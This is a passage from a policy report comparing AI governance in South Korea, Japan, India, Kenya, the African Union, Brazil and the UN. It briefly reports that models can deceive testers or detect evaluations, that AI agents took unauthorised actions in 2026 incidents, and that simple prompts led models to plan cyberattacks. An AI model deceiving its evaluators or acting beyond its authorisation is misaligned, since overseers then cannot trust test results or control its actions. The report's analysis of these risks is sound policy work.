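South Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025, translated by CSET) defines high-impact AI as AI that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in one of ten areas, including drinking water, medical devices, criminal investigations, hiring and loans. Companies must manage the risks, explain results where they can, protect users, keep a person in charge and document these measures.

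According to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, official guidelines considerably narrow the category of high-impact AI. For example, a system that ranks job applicants probably falls outside it if a recruiter with real authority reviews the ranking and decides, but probably counts as high-impact if the recruiter only rubber-stamps the ranking.

When the law took effect, the government said that no Korean service yet belonged in this category. The newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported that by September 2026 companies had asked the government to confirm a system's status only about ten times. Perhaps few companies run such systems, or perhaps many have decided for themselves that they don't. A lawyer quoted in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) complained in November that it was still unclear which duties applied to which companies.

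### The compute threshold

The Korean term for frontier AI is "high-performance AI". The Act leaves the compute threshold to a decree, which sets it at 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs during training. This is a total, so the several English descriptions that add "per second" are mistaken.

A common way to estimate this total is to multiply six by the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable values) and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold, though xAI has not confirmed this.

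The safety duties apply only to models that cross the threshold, use state-of-the-art technology and could have broad, serious effects on people's lives, safety or rights. In January 2026 the government believed that no model in the world met all these conditions, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate for Grok 4, unless officials doubted the estimate or thought the model didn't meet one of the other conditions.

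Korean developers are probably well below the threshold. In July 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the government was giving each company in its national model programme 753 of Nvidia's B200 chips. He thought that about 10,000 would allow them to match Mythos, a leading model from Anthropic (서, 2026, *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"⋯배경훈 "GPU 지원 있으면 미토스급 모델 개발"*). If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, which is plausible for training, 753 chips would need more than four years to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, while 10,000 would need less than four months. The rule therefore has little effect on Korean companies today, but it could apply to them if the minister secures the larger number of chips.

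Developers of models that meet all the conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and monitor the model for accidents. Eichen reports that, under the guidelines, loss of control counts as an accident and developers should report serious accidents to the science ministry within 24 hours. Triolo thought the US-China alert channel would need domestic rules of this kind.

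### Penalties and the grace period

The minister can order a company that breaks the Act to stop or correct the violation. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of legal powers to halt AI systems, counts this as such a power because the minister can suspend a high-impact service until its safeguards are in place.

Fines are much weaker, with a maximum of 30 million won (about $20,000), which is trivial for any company that can afford a training run of this size. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists three violations that can lead to a fine: failing to notify users, failing to appoint a required Korean representative, and disobeying an order. A developer that skips its risk assessment would therefore receive an order first and be fined only if it disobeyed.

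The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year. During that time, it will generally put off investigations and fines except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Eichen points out that the ministry can still issue orders. But the Act bases orders on the results of investigations, so the ministry will probably issue few until the grace period ends.

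Some critics consider the law too weak, and others too demanding. Min wrote in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* that the draft decree made regulation "largely symbolic". Start-ups found the law vague and burdensome, and in an industry group's survey of 101 of them, 98 per cent had no system for complying. Both complaints could be fair, since a small company has to work out the labelling rules now, while the duties for frontier models may not yet apply to anyone.

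The Act counts as a binding rule on the scale of results, but there is no public evidence that it has changed any frontier developer's conduct.

### Where the threshold came from

The Ministry of Science and ICT's press release *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that, in setting the compute threshold, officials considered foreign rules "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard". It also cites the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26. A government is unlikely to give much clearer evidence that it copied a foreign rule.

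The American standard came from President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump had revoked months before the Korean ministry drafted its decree.

The EU, by contrast, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and can also classify models below that threshold as risky (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). The largest Llama 3.1 model is above the European threshold but below the Korean one. By choosing the American threshold and adding two more conditions, South Korea exempted many models that the EU covers.

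Safety researchers may have influenced the threshold indirectly. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, used 10^26 as an example of a possible threshold three months before Biden's order. If the American drafters took the number from such work, the researchers influenced South Korea without having to persuade anyone there.

Companies tried to influence the rules. CCIA (2025), an American technology trade association, objected to the draft's provisions on transparency and high-impact AI, among others. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, called compute thresholds a blunt tool. The ministry kept its threshold anyway. No published consultation response shows safety researchers asking for it.

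### Did the Seoul summit matter?

South Korea and Britain hosted the second AI safety summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, which led to the network of institutes that China later hoped to join. Companies also made voluntary safety commitments.

South Korean legislators had been working on an AI bill since 2021, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* (2025). A version from February 2023, nine months before the Bletchley summit, already had duties for AI in energy, drinking water, health and transport (*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, 2023). In July 2023 the country's human rights commission urged legislators to bring the bill closer to the EU's proposed law. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) suggests that the country caught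 an "AI safety bug" by hosting the Seoul summit and that its politicians then rushed to legislate, but the dates don't support this for most of the law.

The separate duties for high-performance AI are a more plausible result of the Seoul summit, since they don't appear in that account of the 2023 bill. But Biden's order and the final European law also came out between the two versions, and the ministry mentions foreign rules, not the summit, when it explains its threshold.

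Domestic politics explains the vote itself. The Assembly merged 19 bills. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, 12 came from the opposition, five from the governing party and two from members of both. A parliamentary committee approved the merged bill unanimously, and the Assembly passed it three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol's failed attempt to impose martial law. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* describes disagreements about the law's scope, copyright and the ministry's power to investigate companies. These are the usual concerns of businesses and ministries rather than of people worried about loss of control.

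The summit had a clearer effect on institutions. South Korea made its plan for an AI safety institute official there, according to 유, 노 and colleagues, researchers at a state-backed software institute. As host, the government needed something to announce, and Britain, the United States and Japan already had institutes it could copy. Private researchers did little beyond helping to make such institutes fashionable.

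The Korean institute opened that November, and the AI Basic Act later gave it a legal basis. Besides testing AI agents with its Singaporean counterpart, it is supposed to lead the country's work with foreign developers on cyber risks. In April 2026 Bae announced that the government had tested the cyber abilities of recent models and found that simple prompts were enough to make them search for software flaws and plan attacks, ZDNet Korea reported. Its headline was that the government had tested Mythos, but Bae mentioned only "the latest model", and Anthropic had given Mythos to only about 40 organisations.

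### Japan's preference for voluntary codes

Japan tried to lead on AI governance without regulating companies at home. As chair of the G7, it started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023. That October, the G7 published principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under the code, developers should test for risks before release, watch for misuse afterwards, share information about incidents and protect their models from theft.

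Governments with very different laws can all support a code like this, which makes it useful to diplomats. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, began publishing companies' own reports on how they follow the code. Outsiders can compare these reports, but companies don't have to submit one, and a company that describes its tests may still have done them badly.

In February 2024, a working group of Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party outlined a law that would have imposed safety duties on developers of designated large models and penalized violations. The law that parliament passed in May 2025 left these out. It promotes AI research and use, sets up a headquarters under the prime minister, and lets the government investigate harmful cases and advise companies. Companies are required to cooperate but are not fined if they don't.

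Existing Japanese laws on privacy, copyright and product safety still apply to AI. Officials also have some informal power, since a Japanese company that ignores a ministry's guidance may damage a relationship it needs. This probably works less well on an American developer with few staff in Tokyo.

Japan's AI safety institute opened in February 2024 inside a government agency for information technology. It has published guides to evaluating AI systems and to testing them with deliberate attacks, but it cannot require companies to use them. Japan's independent AI safety groups are small. AI Safety Tokyo has helped run technical conferences that brought foreign safety researchers to the city, and the AI Alignment Network promotes research on keeping AI in line with human intentions. Both have made it easier for Japanese researchers to enter the field, but no public record shows that either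 group's work led to a government decision.

### Why the two countries diverged

Outreach does little to explain why South Korea adopted binding rules and Japan did not, because both countries had so much of it. Both signed the Bletchley declaration, took part in the Seoul summit and joined the network of institutes. These contacts better explain what the two countries have in common, especially their safety institutes, though even there other governments did most of the persuading.

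Industrial policy explains why both laws are gentle. South Korea's AI action plan for 2026 to 2028 aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers, and Japan wants to be the easiest place to develop and use AI. Bae rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026. He argued that a leading country can moderate its pace, but that a country still catching up is in a different position, according to 박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*. Because both governments have such economic ambitions, these cannot explain why only one of them adopted binding duties.

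South Korea copied its threshold and much of its law's structure from American and European texts. Japanese officials could read the same texts, so something within South Korea must have made its politicians more willing to borrow from them. The most likely reason is that legislators from both main parties had been proposing AI laws for years, and the human rights commission wanted them to go further. In Japan, the ministries already had voluntary guidelines and the government had spent two years promoting a voluntary code abroad, so a strict domestic law would have fit poorly with its approach.

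South Korea may yet move further from Japan. Legislators introduced nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act in about six weeks in the summer of 2026. One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). Its sponsors cited the dangers of new high-performance models, so more capable AI probably did more to prompt the bill than any summit. In November the national AI committee decided that the government should generally amend existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Advocates who want stricter rules for frontier models can therefore try to amend an existing law in Seoul, while in Tokyo they would first have to persuade the government that voluntary codes are not enough.

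## India and the 2026 AI Impact Summit

By the start of 2026, South Korea and Japan had AI laws, while India had voluntary guidelines and no plan for a dedicated law. That February, India hosted the fourth of the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, and the first in a developing country. The summits had been one of the few ways people worried about catastrophic risk could reach heads of government, so India's choice of agenda mattered to them.

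### From "Safety" to "Impact"

Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit, and India chose the name AI Impact Summit. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from the Carnegie Endowment's Indian centre, counts the references to "AI safety" in each summit's declaration.

| Summit | References to "AI safety" | Endorsed by |
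|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 0 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |

The New Delhi signatories wrote "secure and trusted AI" instead. Counting words is a crude measure, and the 15 references at Bletchley were not binding, but the subject of the summits had also changed. At Bletchley, governments discussed what the most powerful models might do. In Paris, they gave more attention to sustainability, human rights and inclusion. The Indian organisers mainly wanted to know how farmers, patients and schools could benefit from AI that other people had built.

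This change began before India's summit. More than half of the references had disappeared by the Paris summit, where the United States and Britain refused to sign even the milder text. The Americans objected to heavy European regulation, while the British thought the text was unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. Days later, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and that June the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own. If India had put catastrophic risk at the top of the agenda, it would probably have struggled to get an American signature.

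### What India wanted

India wanted to show that a developing country could set the terms of a global discussion about technology. Singh and colleagues describe its position as a "third way" between the visions of the major AI powers. The organisers arranged the summit around three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups, or "chakras", one of which dealt with safe and trusted AI.

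Prestige was clearly part of the summit's appeal to India. Twenty-two heads of state or government came, along with about 600,000 other visitors. India also wanted investment and computing power. Companies announced more than $200 billion of AI investment, and the government set a target of 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that run most AI) by the end of 2026. India joined Pax Silica, the American-led technology coalition, as Fortune (2026) reported.

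### How safety groups took part

The working group on safe and trusted AI was the most direct route into the official process. It proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of resources for testing, evaluating and deploying AI in developing countries. It is not publicly known whether officials, Indian academics or foreign safety groups first suggested the idea.

Outside the formal negotiations, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published an argument before the summit that safety should not be just one of seven themes, because the other six depended on it. It also warned that if today's models can deceive the people who test them, more dangerous models might slip past national testing systems. India's AI safety institute was not on the agenda at that point.

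Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute spoke at a briefing that AI Safety Connect held during the summit. In *Why India may need a middle-power AI alliance to secure digital sovereignty*, the journalist Punam Singh (2026) reported on the idea of a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. Countries that cannot match the United States or China on their own would pool their money and data.

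The proposal suited an Indian audience better than a warning about extinction would have, because it offered India a share in advanced AI. However, a shared laboratory would make AI safer only if its members gave it strict rules, since without them they would just be funding another competitor at the frontier.

These activities gave safety groups a hearing, but no official is known to have credited any of them with changing the summit's texts.

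### What the governments and companies signed

On 21 February the Indian IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said 86 countries and two international organisations had signed the declaration, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Some headlines reported this as 88 countries. Others signed later, and within days Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) listed 89 countries and the EU. By April, Singh and colleagues counted 92 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

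India's declaration won the broadest support in the summit series but required very little of its signatories. China, Russia and every member of the G7 signed it. The United States signed even though its delegation used the summit to reject global governance of AI, according to The Asia Group, a consultancy. The US could do both because the declaration is non-binding.

Separately, thirteen developers, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that policymakers can study the effects on jobs and productivity, and to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultures.

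Of the things safety researchers want, the clearest result of the summit was a promise of better testing across languages. Singapore's tests had already found that protection against data leaks was inconsistent across languages, so more testing could expose real failures. But the promise's stated aim is to make models more reliable and accessible. A company could keep the promise by checking that its model answers medical questions well in Tamil, without checking whether the model will help someone make a weapon in Tamil.

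The signatories weakened the idea that AI's benefits depend on safety. They tied those benefits to public trust and called for a deeper understanding of AI's "potential security aspects". They looked to voluntary industry measures, technical fixes and policies that enable innovation for solutions. The word "security" describes attacks on AI systems, and attacks that use them, better than it describes a system that escapes its operators' control.

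Seven months before the summit, the scientists at the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai had asked for mandatory testing and an international body to coordinate standards. The governments in New Delhi agreed to neither and did not found a joint laboratory. The companies did not repeat the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks were too great. Those that had signed in Seoul were still supposed to keep it, but the New Delhi commitments did not extend it to the Indian developers.

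### An institute without a building

India announced its AI safety institute in January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" model, with the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, as the hub. Universities, research bodies and companies join it and take on projects under the Mission's "Safe and Trusted" heading.

This arrangement is cheap and uses experts India already has. Its weakness is that no team has to set aside its other work to test a new model the week it comes out.

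Singer and colleagues found that India's announcement of the institute did not discuss loss of control. In July 2026 the government described a broader role for the institute, covering safety research, standards, testing and the evaluation of emerging risks, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*. That role could include work on loss of control, but 18 months after the announcement the government still described the institute as "being established". The institute has no power to license frontier models or order a shutdown.

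In October the Hindustan Times published an opinion piece titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), which suggests that the existing institute had had little noticeable effect. In November the government was still working to make the institute operational, according to Mint's *AI governance* (2026).

The institute is part of a wider policy that India set out in its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025. The guidelines contain seven principles, along with recommendations in six areas: infrastructure, training, regulation, risk mitigation, accountability and institutions. They favour amending existing laws where necessary and otherwise relying on voluntary measures, some of which might become compulsory. They also acknowledge that AI agents, especially several working together, might force India to rethink its approach.

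The government has carried out parts of this plan. In February 2026 it tightened the rules on deepfakes. In April it set up a group to coordinate ministries and a committee of experts to advise on technology and policy. By June it had expanded shared computing capacity to more than 45,000 GPUs, just under half of its target for the end of the year.

### The case for development first

An Indian minister has a limited budget and few officials who understand AI. A model that cannot handle a farmer's language is of no use to the farmer, however safe it is. People already lose money to AI-assisted scams and suffer from deepfakes, while a catastrophic loss of control has not yet happened. On this view, money spent on frontier safety may help no one, while spending on computing power, language data or fraud prevention helps people whom the government can identify.

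The minister can also ask who writes the rules. Testing frontier models requires access to them and staff who understand them, and American and Chinese developers have most of both, so they would strongly influence what counts as safe. Large companies can also afford demanding tests that might stop a newcomer. Singh and colleagues worry that governance could entrench the existing concentration of technological power.

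President Biden's "diffusion rule" sorted countries by how freely they could buy advanced chips, and India was dissatisfied with its place. Rudra Chaudhuri, the director of Carnegie India, recalled this at an official pre-summit event in December 2025, according to Lokmat Times. The Trump administration had scrapped the rule by then. In June 2026, however, the United States restricted two of Anthropic's most capable models on national security grounds, and access began to return only in July. An Indian company that depended on them would have had no say in the decision.

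Safety advocates reply that dangerous AI can harm countries that did not build it. Prashant Mali, a lawyer quoted by The Free Press Journal, said India "can certainly become the victim" of a frontier model. If Indian hospitals and banks adopt foreign AI agents, India takes on the risk without controlling how developers train them. Safety can also support adoption, because people may stop using a technology that fails badly. In that sense, safety testing is part of the infrastructure India needs, along with chips and data.

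This is a good answer to the claim that safety can wait until India builds frontier models, but a less convincing answer to the problem of who has power. India could avoid burdening its own start-ups by copying South Korea and applying frontier rules only above a very high compute threshold. But it would still depend on foreign companies to reveal what their models can do, and on foreign governments to keep supplying those models. India could ask for a share in running the tests in return for supporting international rules. The "CERN for AI" proposal is meant to address the same concern by giving middle powers something they own.

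The two sides also compete for the same people. A tester who spends a year checking medical advice in Indian languages cannot spend that year testing for cyberattacks by autonomous agents. How India should divide that work depends largely on how likely and how close catastrophic risks are. Before the summer of 2026, many Indian officials had seen little reason for alarm about those risks.

### After the summer incidents

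The attack on Hugging Face in July and the other incidents involving AI agents started a new debate in India. In September, *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) argued for independent checks on systems and for rules that give different users different levels of access. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported a renewed debate over binding oversight and independent testing.

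The government did not accept calls for a slowdown. IT ministry sources said on 21 September that they saw no reason to pause Indian research because "we are not at the frontier end of it." But they counted unauthorised actions by AI agents as cyber incidents, which organisations already had to report, and said they were tightening the deadlines and content requirements for those reports (Business Standard, *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications*, 2026).

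India then made a larger change by moving towards an AI law. As late as December 2025, the ministry's top civil servant had said India was not planning a dedicated AI law. On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on such a law within a month. On 23 October he said AI's risks had "crossed a threshold" and now required legislation, as Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* reported. He wanted people to control AI agents and models, with "some equivalent of stopping things if they go out of control". That is much closer to what safety researchers ask for than anything in the February declaration.

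Vaishnaw suggested the nuclear industry as a model, because countries had agreed on principles to govern it. The comparison is slightly awkward for India, which has refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that it favours states that already had the bomb. Indian officials could make the same complaint about any AI agreement that leaves today's AI leaders in charge.

Officials were also considering separate requirements for frontier models, according to NDTV's *India Weighs US-Style Frontier AI Safeguards As Government Prepares New Law*. Before releasing a powerful model, developers might have to test it in a controlled environment and pass a vetting process, and they might have to restrict some of its functions or who can use it. Officials had not decided which models the requirements would cover, and NDTV noted that training compute alone would not capture every risk.

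Such rules are far from certain to become law. In November, a ministry official told Hindustan Times (*As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*) that strict rules from the ministry would affect everyone, while regulators in critical sectors could be stricter. The telecoms regulator had already published draft guidelines on 30 October. TelecomTalk's *TRAI Proposes That Telcos Track Customer Reports of AI Harm* (2026) explains that these would require telecoms companies to report serious AI incidents and hold them responsible for systems they bought from outside suppliers.

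The timing suggests that the incidents were the main cause of the change. Safety groups had made their case in New Delhi in February, but the government kept to its voluntary guidelines for months afterwards. It moved towards a law only after agents had attacked real systems and people inside the leading companies had warned publicly about the risks. The American restrictions in June also gave officials an example to study. Ravindran and Joshi's call for tiered access resembles one of the options officials later discussed, but both ideas could have come from American developers, who were already limiting access to their strongest models. Safety researchers probably influenced the choice of remedies more than the decision to legislate.

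So far only the official wording has changed. On 16 November, NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* cited unnamed sources as saying that the consultation paper could appear in December, with 60 days for comments and perhaps a bill in parliament's budget session. The ministry had not published the paper by 6 December. Officials attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

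## Africa, Latin America and the United Nations

India's market is large enough that developers might accept safety tests to stay in it. Few governments in Africa or Latin America can count on that leverage, and neither region has a company that trains frontier models. A ministry in Nairobi that wanted to act on catastrophic risk could still attach conditions to the AI systems it buys, test foreign systems, or use its vote in international bodies. Each of these requires officials who know the subject, so outreach in both regions has mostly meant training people and bringing governments into bodies that others set up.

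### Few officials and other people's money

Kenya has one of Africa's more developed technology sectors, but few officials who can work on AI safety. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) warns that gaps in officials' skills could keep departments from maintaining the AI systems they buy. The Global Center on AI Governance's *African countries are racing to create AI strategies* cites a 2024 index in which Kenya scored 4.68 out of 100 for government action on responsible AI.

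Governments have asked for help with AI. A 2021 survey of 32 African countries by UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, found that civil servants, judges and members of parliament needed training in it. As in Haas's account, officials were looking for experts, though not necessarily experts on catastrophic risk.

Money is also short. The International Science Council (2026) reports that most funding for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign governments and multinational companies. The European Union and Germany helped pay for Kenya's national strategy. The strategy sorts interested groups by influence, listing foreign aid agencies among those that "must be involved" and citizens among those to involve "periodically". Zambia wrote its strategy with help from the Tony Blair Institute, the Finnish government and a programme of the American aid agency USAID. The United States closed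 USAID the year after Zambia launched the strategy, which shows that such support can disappear quickly.

Foreign money also makes influence harder to trace. If a donor that cares about AI safety helps pay for a strategy that then mentions safety, the wording might have come from the donor's staff, from local researchers, or from drafters who guessed what the donor would like to read.

### Kenya promises a safety institute

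In November 2024 Kenya joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as its only African member, although it had no institute of its own. Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy for technology, represented it in San Francisco, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. Kenya's national AI strategy, released in March 2025, promised a "national AI risk and safety institute", along with local safety standards and audits. The strategy measures progress on all of these by the number of policies and regulations adopted, so the government could report success without opening the institute.

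Kenya's AI strategy says very little about catastrophic risk. It cites the Bletchley Declaration and warns that people could use AI for automated cyberattacks, disinformation and surveillance. The eight public concerns it aims to address include jobs, privacy and unequal access to technology. It doesn't discuss biological weapons, and the only "loss of control" it mentions is over Kenyan data held in foreign data centres. Some people interviewed for the strategy wanted Kenya to define AI safety "in the context of the Global South", which suggests they thought the usual definition left something out.

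Imitation of other countries explains Kenya's promise of a safety institute well. Kenya's drafters reviewed other countries' strategies and described how the Bletchley summit had led to safety institutes. A desire for prestige probably contributed, since Kenya wants to lead Africa in AI. Chinese experts had argued for an institute as a way to join the network of safety institutes, but Kenya had already joined when it promised its own.

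J. Nusu Mwamanzi of Kenya's ICT ministry, who was secretary of the strategy's eight-member steering committee, had been close to the discussion of frontier risks. He was Kenya's nominee to the panel that advised on the first full International AI Safety Report, which came out two months before the strategy. He could not have settled the strategy's contents alone, but the government more likely left out catastrophic risk because it thought other problems were more pressing, as many Indian officials did, than because it was unaware of the risk.

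When *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety* was published, no African country had a dedicated safety institute. The paper found meaningful activity on AI safety only in Kenya, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa.

### What ILINA can show

The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains African researchers to work on AI safety and governance, and is open about wanting to influence policy. Its guide for fellowship applicants, *JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, calls for projects that would help African policymakers govern AI "in ways aligned with AI safety objectives". Fellows might, for example, turn the results of safety tests into recommendations for a particular country.

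ILINA has had some success reaching people who discuss policy. One of its researchers, Grace Chege, spoke on an online panel at Brookings, a Washington think tank, in February 2025, according to the transcript in *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025). Other African organisers have reached Kenyan officials directly. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* lists Thigo among the speakers at a roundtable that someone from AI Safety South Africa, a group that trains local researchers, appears to have helped organise. These events show that the groups had access to policy circles, but not whether they influenced policy.

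No public document connects ILINA to Kenya's strategy. The strategy lists dozens of contributors from companies such as Microsoft and Safaricom, the Tony Blair Institute and Kenyan universities, but nobody from ILINA. Participants in three large workshops elected the working group that guided the drafting, so a small research programme would have needed support from many of them to win a place. The strategy doesn't name the people interviewed for it, so ILINA's staff may still have spoken to the drafters.

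The University of Cape Town AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes* lists training for more than 20 researchers from at least seven countries, and "tangible influence" on policy in at least two African countries. It is unclear whether these are results or targets. As evidence of influence, the list would need to name the African countries and identify something that an official there wrote or decided differently.

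Training might have an effect later if fellows take jobs in ministries. But ILINA, like AI Safety Asia, is not known to have tracked what its graduates went on to do.

### The African Union's strategy

The African Union (AU) offers a way to reach 55 member states at once. In 2019, its ministers asked for a working group on AI. Online consultations followed in April 2024, and that July in Accra the AU's Executive Council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which is not binding. The OECD's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, lists 2025 to 2030 as the implementation period.

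The strategy's executive summary concentrates on bias, lost jobs, deepfakes, surveillance and damage to indigenous knowledge, but its call for action is broad enough to also cover catastrophic risk. It calls for the AU Commission to hold a yearly conference on AI safety and security and to have African researchers assess the long-term risks, and for member states to find ways of regulating "advanced and complex AI Systems". An advocate could use any of these requests to bring up catastrophic risk, but none shows that the drafters had loss of control in mind.

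UNESCO gave the drafters technical support, and the AU named people from several other UN and African bodies among the contributors. The contributors included Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance. The experts who influenced this government text were mostly specialists in ethics, rights and development. The AU did not name ILINA as a contributor.

Similarities between African and Western statements on AI would be weak evidence that outreach worked, because African institutions had their own reasons to want people in charge of AI. In 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on states to maintain human control over AI and wanted this written into law as a human rights principle. Its argument rested on human rights law and did not depend on a theory of how an advanced system might escape control.

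### Brazil's bill

Brazil has gone further towards binding rules than Kenya. In 2022 its Senate appointed a commission of 18 legal experts, who consulted companies, academics, officials and civil society and delivered a draft that December. The Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced it in May 2023 as bill 2338/2023. Senators rewrote it after more hearings and passed it on 10 December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies gave it to a special committee in 2025 but ended the year without voting on it. The bill remains an official proposal without legal force until the Chamber approves it and Brazil's president signs it.

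The Senate's version bans some uses of AI and puts heavier duties on high-risk systems, with fines of up to 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) for each violation. It also sets duties for general-purpose systems that pose "systemic risk", which the bill describes mainly as harm to people's fundamental rights.

The influence of other groups on this text is easier to see than that of AI safety researchers. Artists and publishers campaigned to be paid when developers train models on their work, and the Senate included that requirement. Opposition senators objected to classifying social media recommendation systems as high-risk, and the Senate removed them from the list.

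The dates also suggest that safety outreach had little influence on the core of the bill. The legal experts finished their draft within days of ChatGPT's release and almost a year before the Bletchley summit. The duties for systemic risk came later, but by then the European Union had used the same term in its AI Act, so copying from the Act is the simplest explanation.

A few programmes in Latin America train people in AI safety. A student group in Buenos Aires teaches introductory courses, for instance, and ML4Good, which began in France, has run an intensive course in Brazil. These courses are mainly for students and young engineers, who may need ten years to reach a post where they could draft laws. No public record links a former participant to the Brazilian bill.

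UNESCO has had more visible influence on governments in the region. Twenty countries from Latin America and the Caribbean drew on its recommendation on AI ethics for their 2023 Santiago Declaration, according to the African Union's review of what other regions had done. These governments were already UNESCO members and had voted for the recommendation themselves, an advantage that no safety group has.

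### The International AI Safety Report

Governments also took part in the International AI Safety Report, but in a weaker role. Countries at Bletchley had agreed to support this evidence review, which Bengio chairs. About 30 governments, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, each nominated someone to its advisory panel. For the first full edition, published in January 2025, these governments included Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile and Mexico.

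Independent experts wrote the AI Safety Report and had the final say over its content, though outside reviewers and advisers nominated by governments commented on drafts. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This is slow and lets a single government weaken a sentence, but afterwards ministers find it hard to disown the result. A government that nominated an adviser to the AI Safety Report can ignore the report without contradicting anything it agreed to.

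The report doesn't recommend policies either. This probably made it easier for governments with opposing views to take part, but it also makes the report's influence harder to trace, because ministries have no recommendations to adopt.

Kenya is a good place to look for influence because it is writing its first national AI policy. iAfrica reports that the ICT ministry leads the work, the Kenyan policy network KICTANet manages it, and the British High Commission supports it. The process began in late 2025. In September 2026, academics and officials met at Daystar University to hear the findings of the report's second edition (Kimaiyo, 2026, *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*). Emmanuel Kata, an official responsible for ICT security, told the meeting that threats were growing as fast as AI.

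The ministry was already validating a draft by then, so the meeting cannot have prompted the policy. The drafters could have read the report before the meeting, since it came out in February. They could also revise the draft after the public consultation that Kata promised.

The final policy might therefore contain better evidence. Kimaiyo relates, among other findings, that some models can detect when they are being tested, so developers may miss dangerous abilities before release. Very few people in Kenyan politics are likely to raise this point unprompted. If the final policy included tests to detect such behaviour and the September draft had not, the report would be a plausible source. Even then, Britain would deserve part of the credit, because it supplies the report's secretariat and is helping Kenya write the policy. Its High Commissioner also praised the two countries' partnership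 on AI safety at the Daystar meeting.

The clearest use of the report elsewhere outside the West was in Singapore, where scientists drew on it for the 2025 Consensus on research priorities.

### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two bodies with one resolution, which it adopted without a vote. Diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain had led the negotiations.

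The first body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years as individuals, and no more than two can have the same nationality. Every year they summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Like the International AI Safety Report, their summary is not supposed to prescribe policy. The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, scientists and civil society. It covers only civilian uses of AI, so it leaves out military questions such as human control over nuclear weapons.

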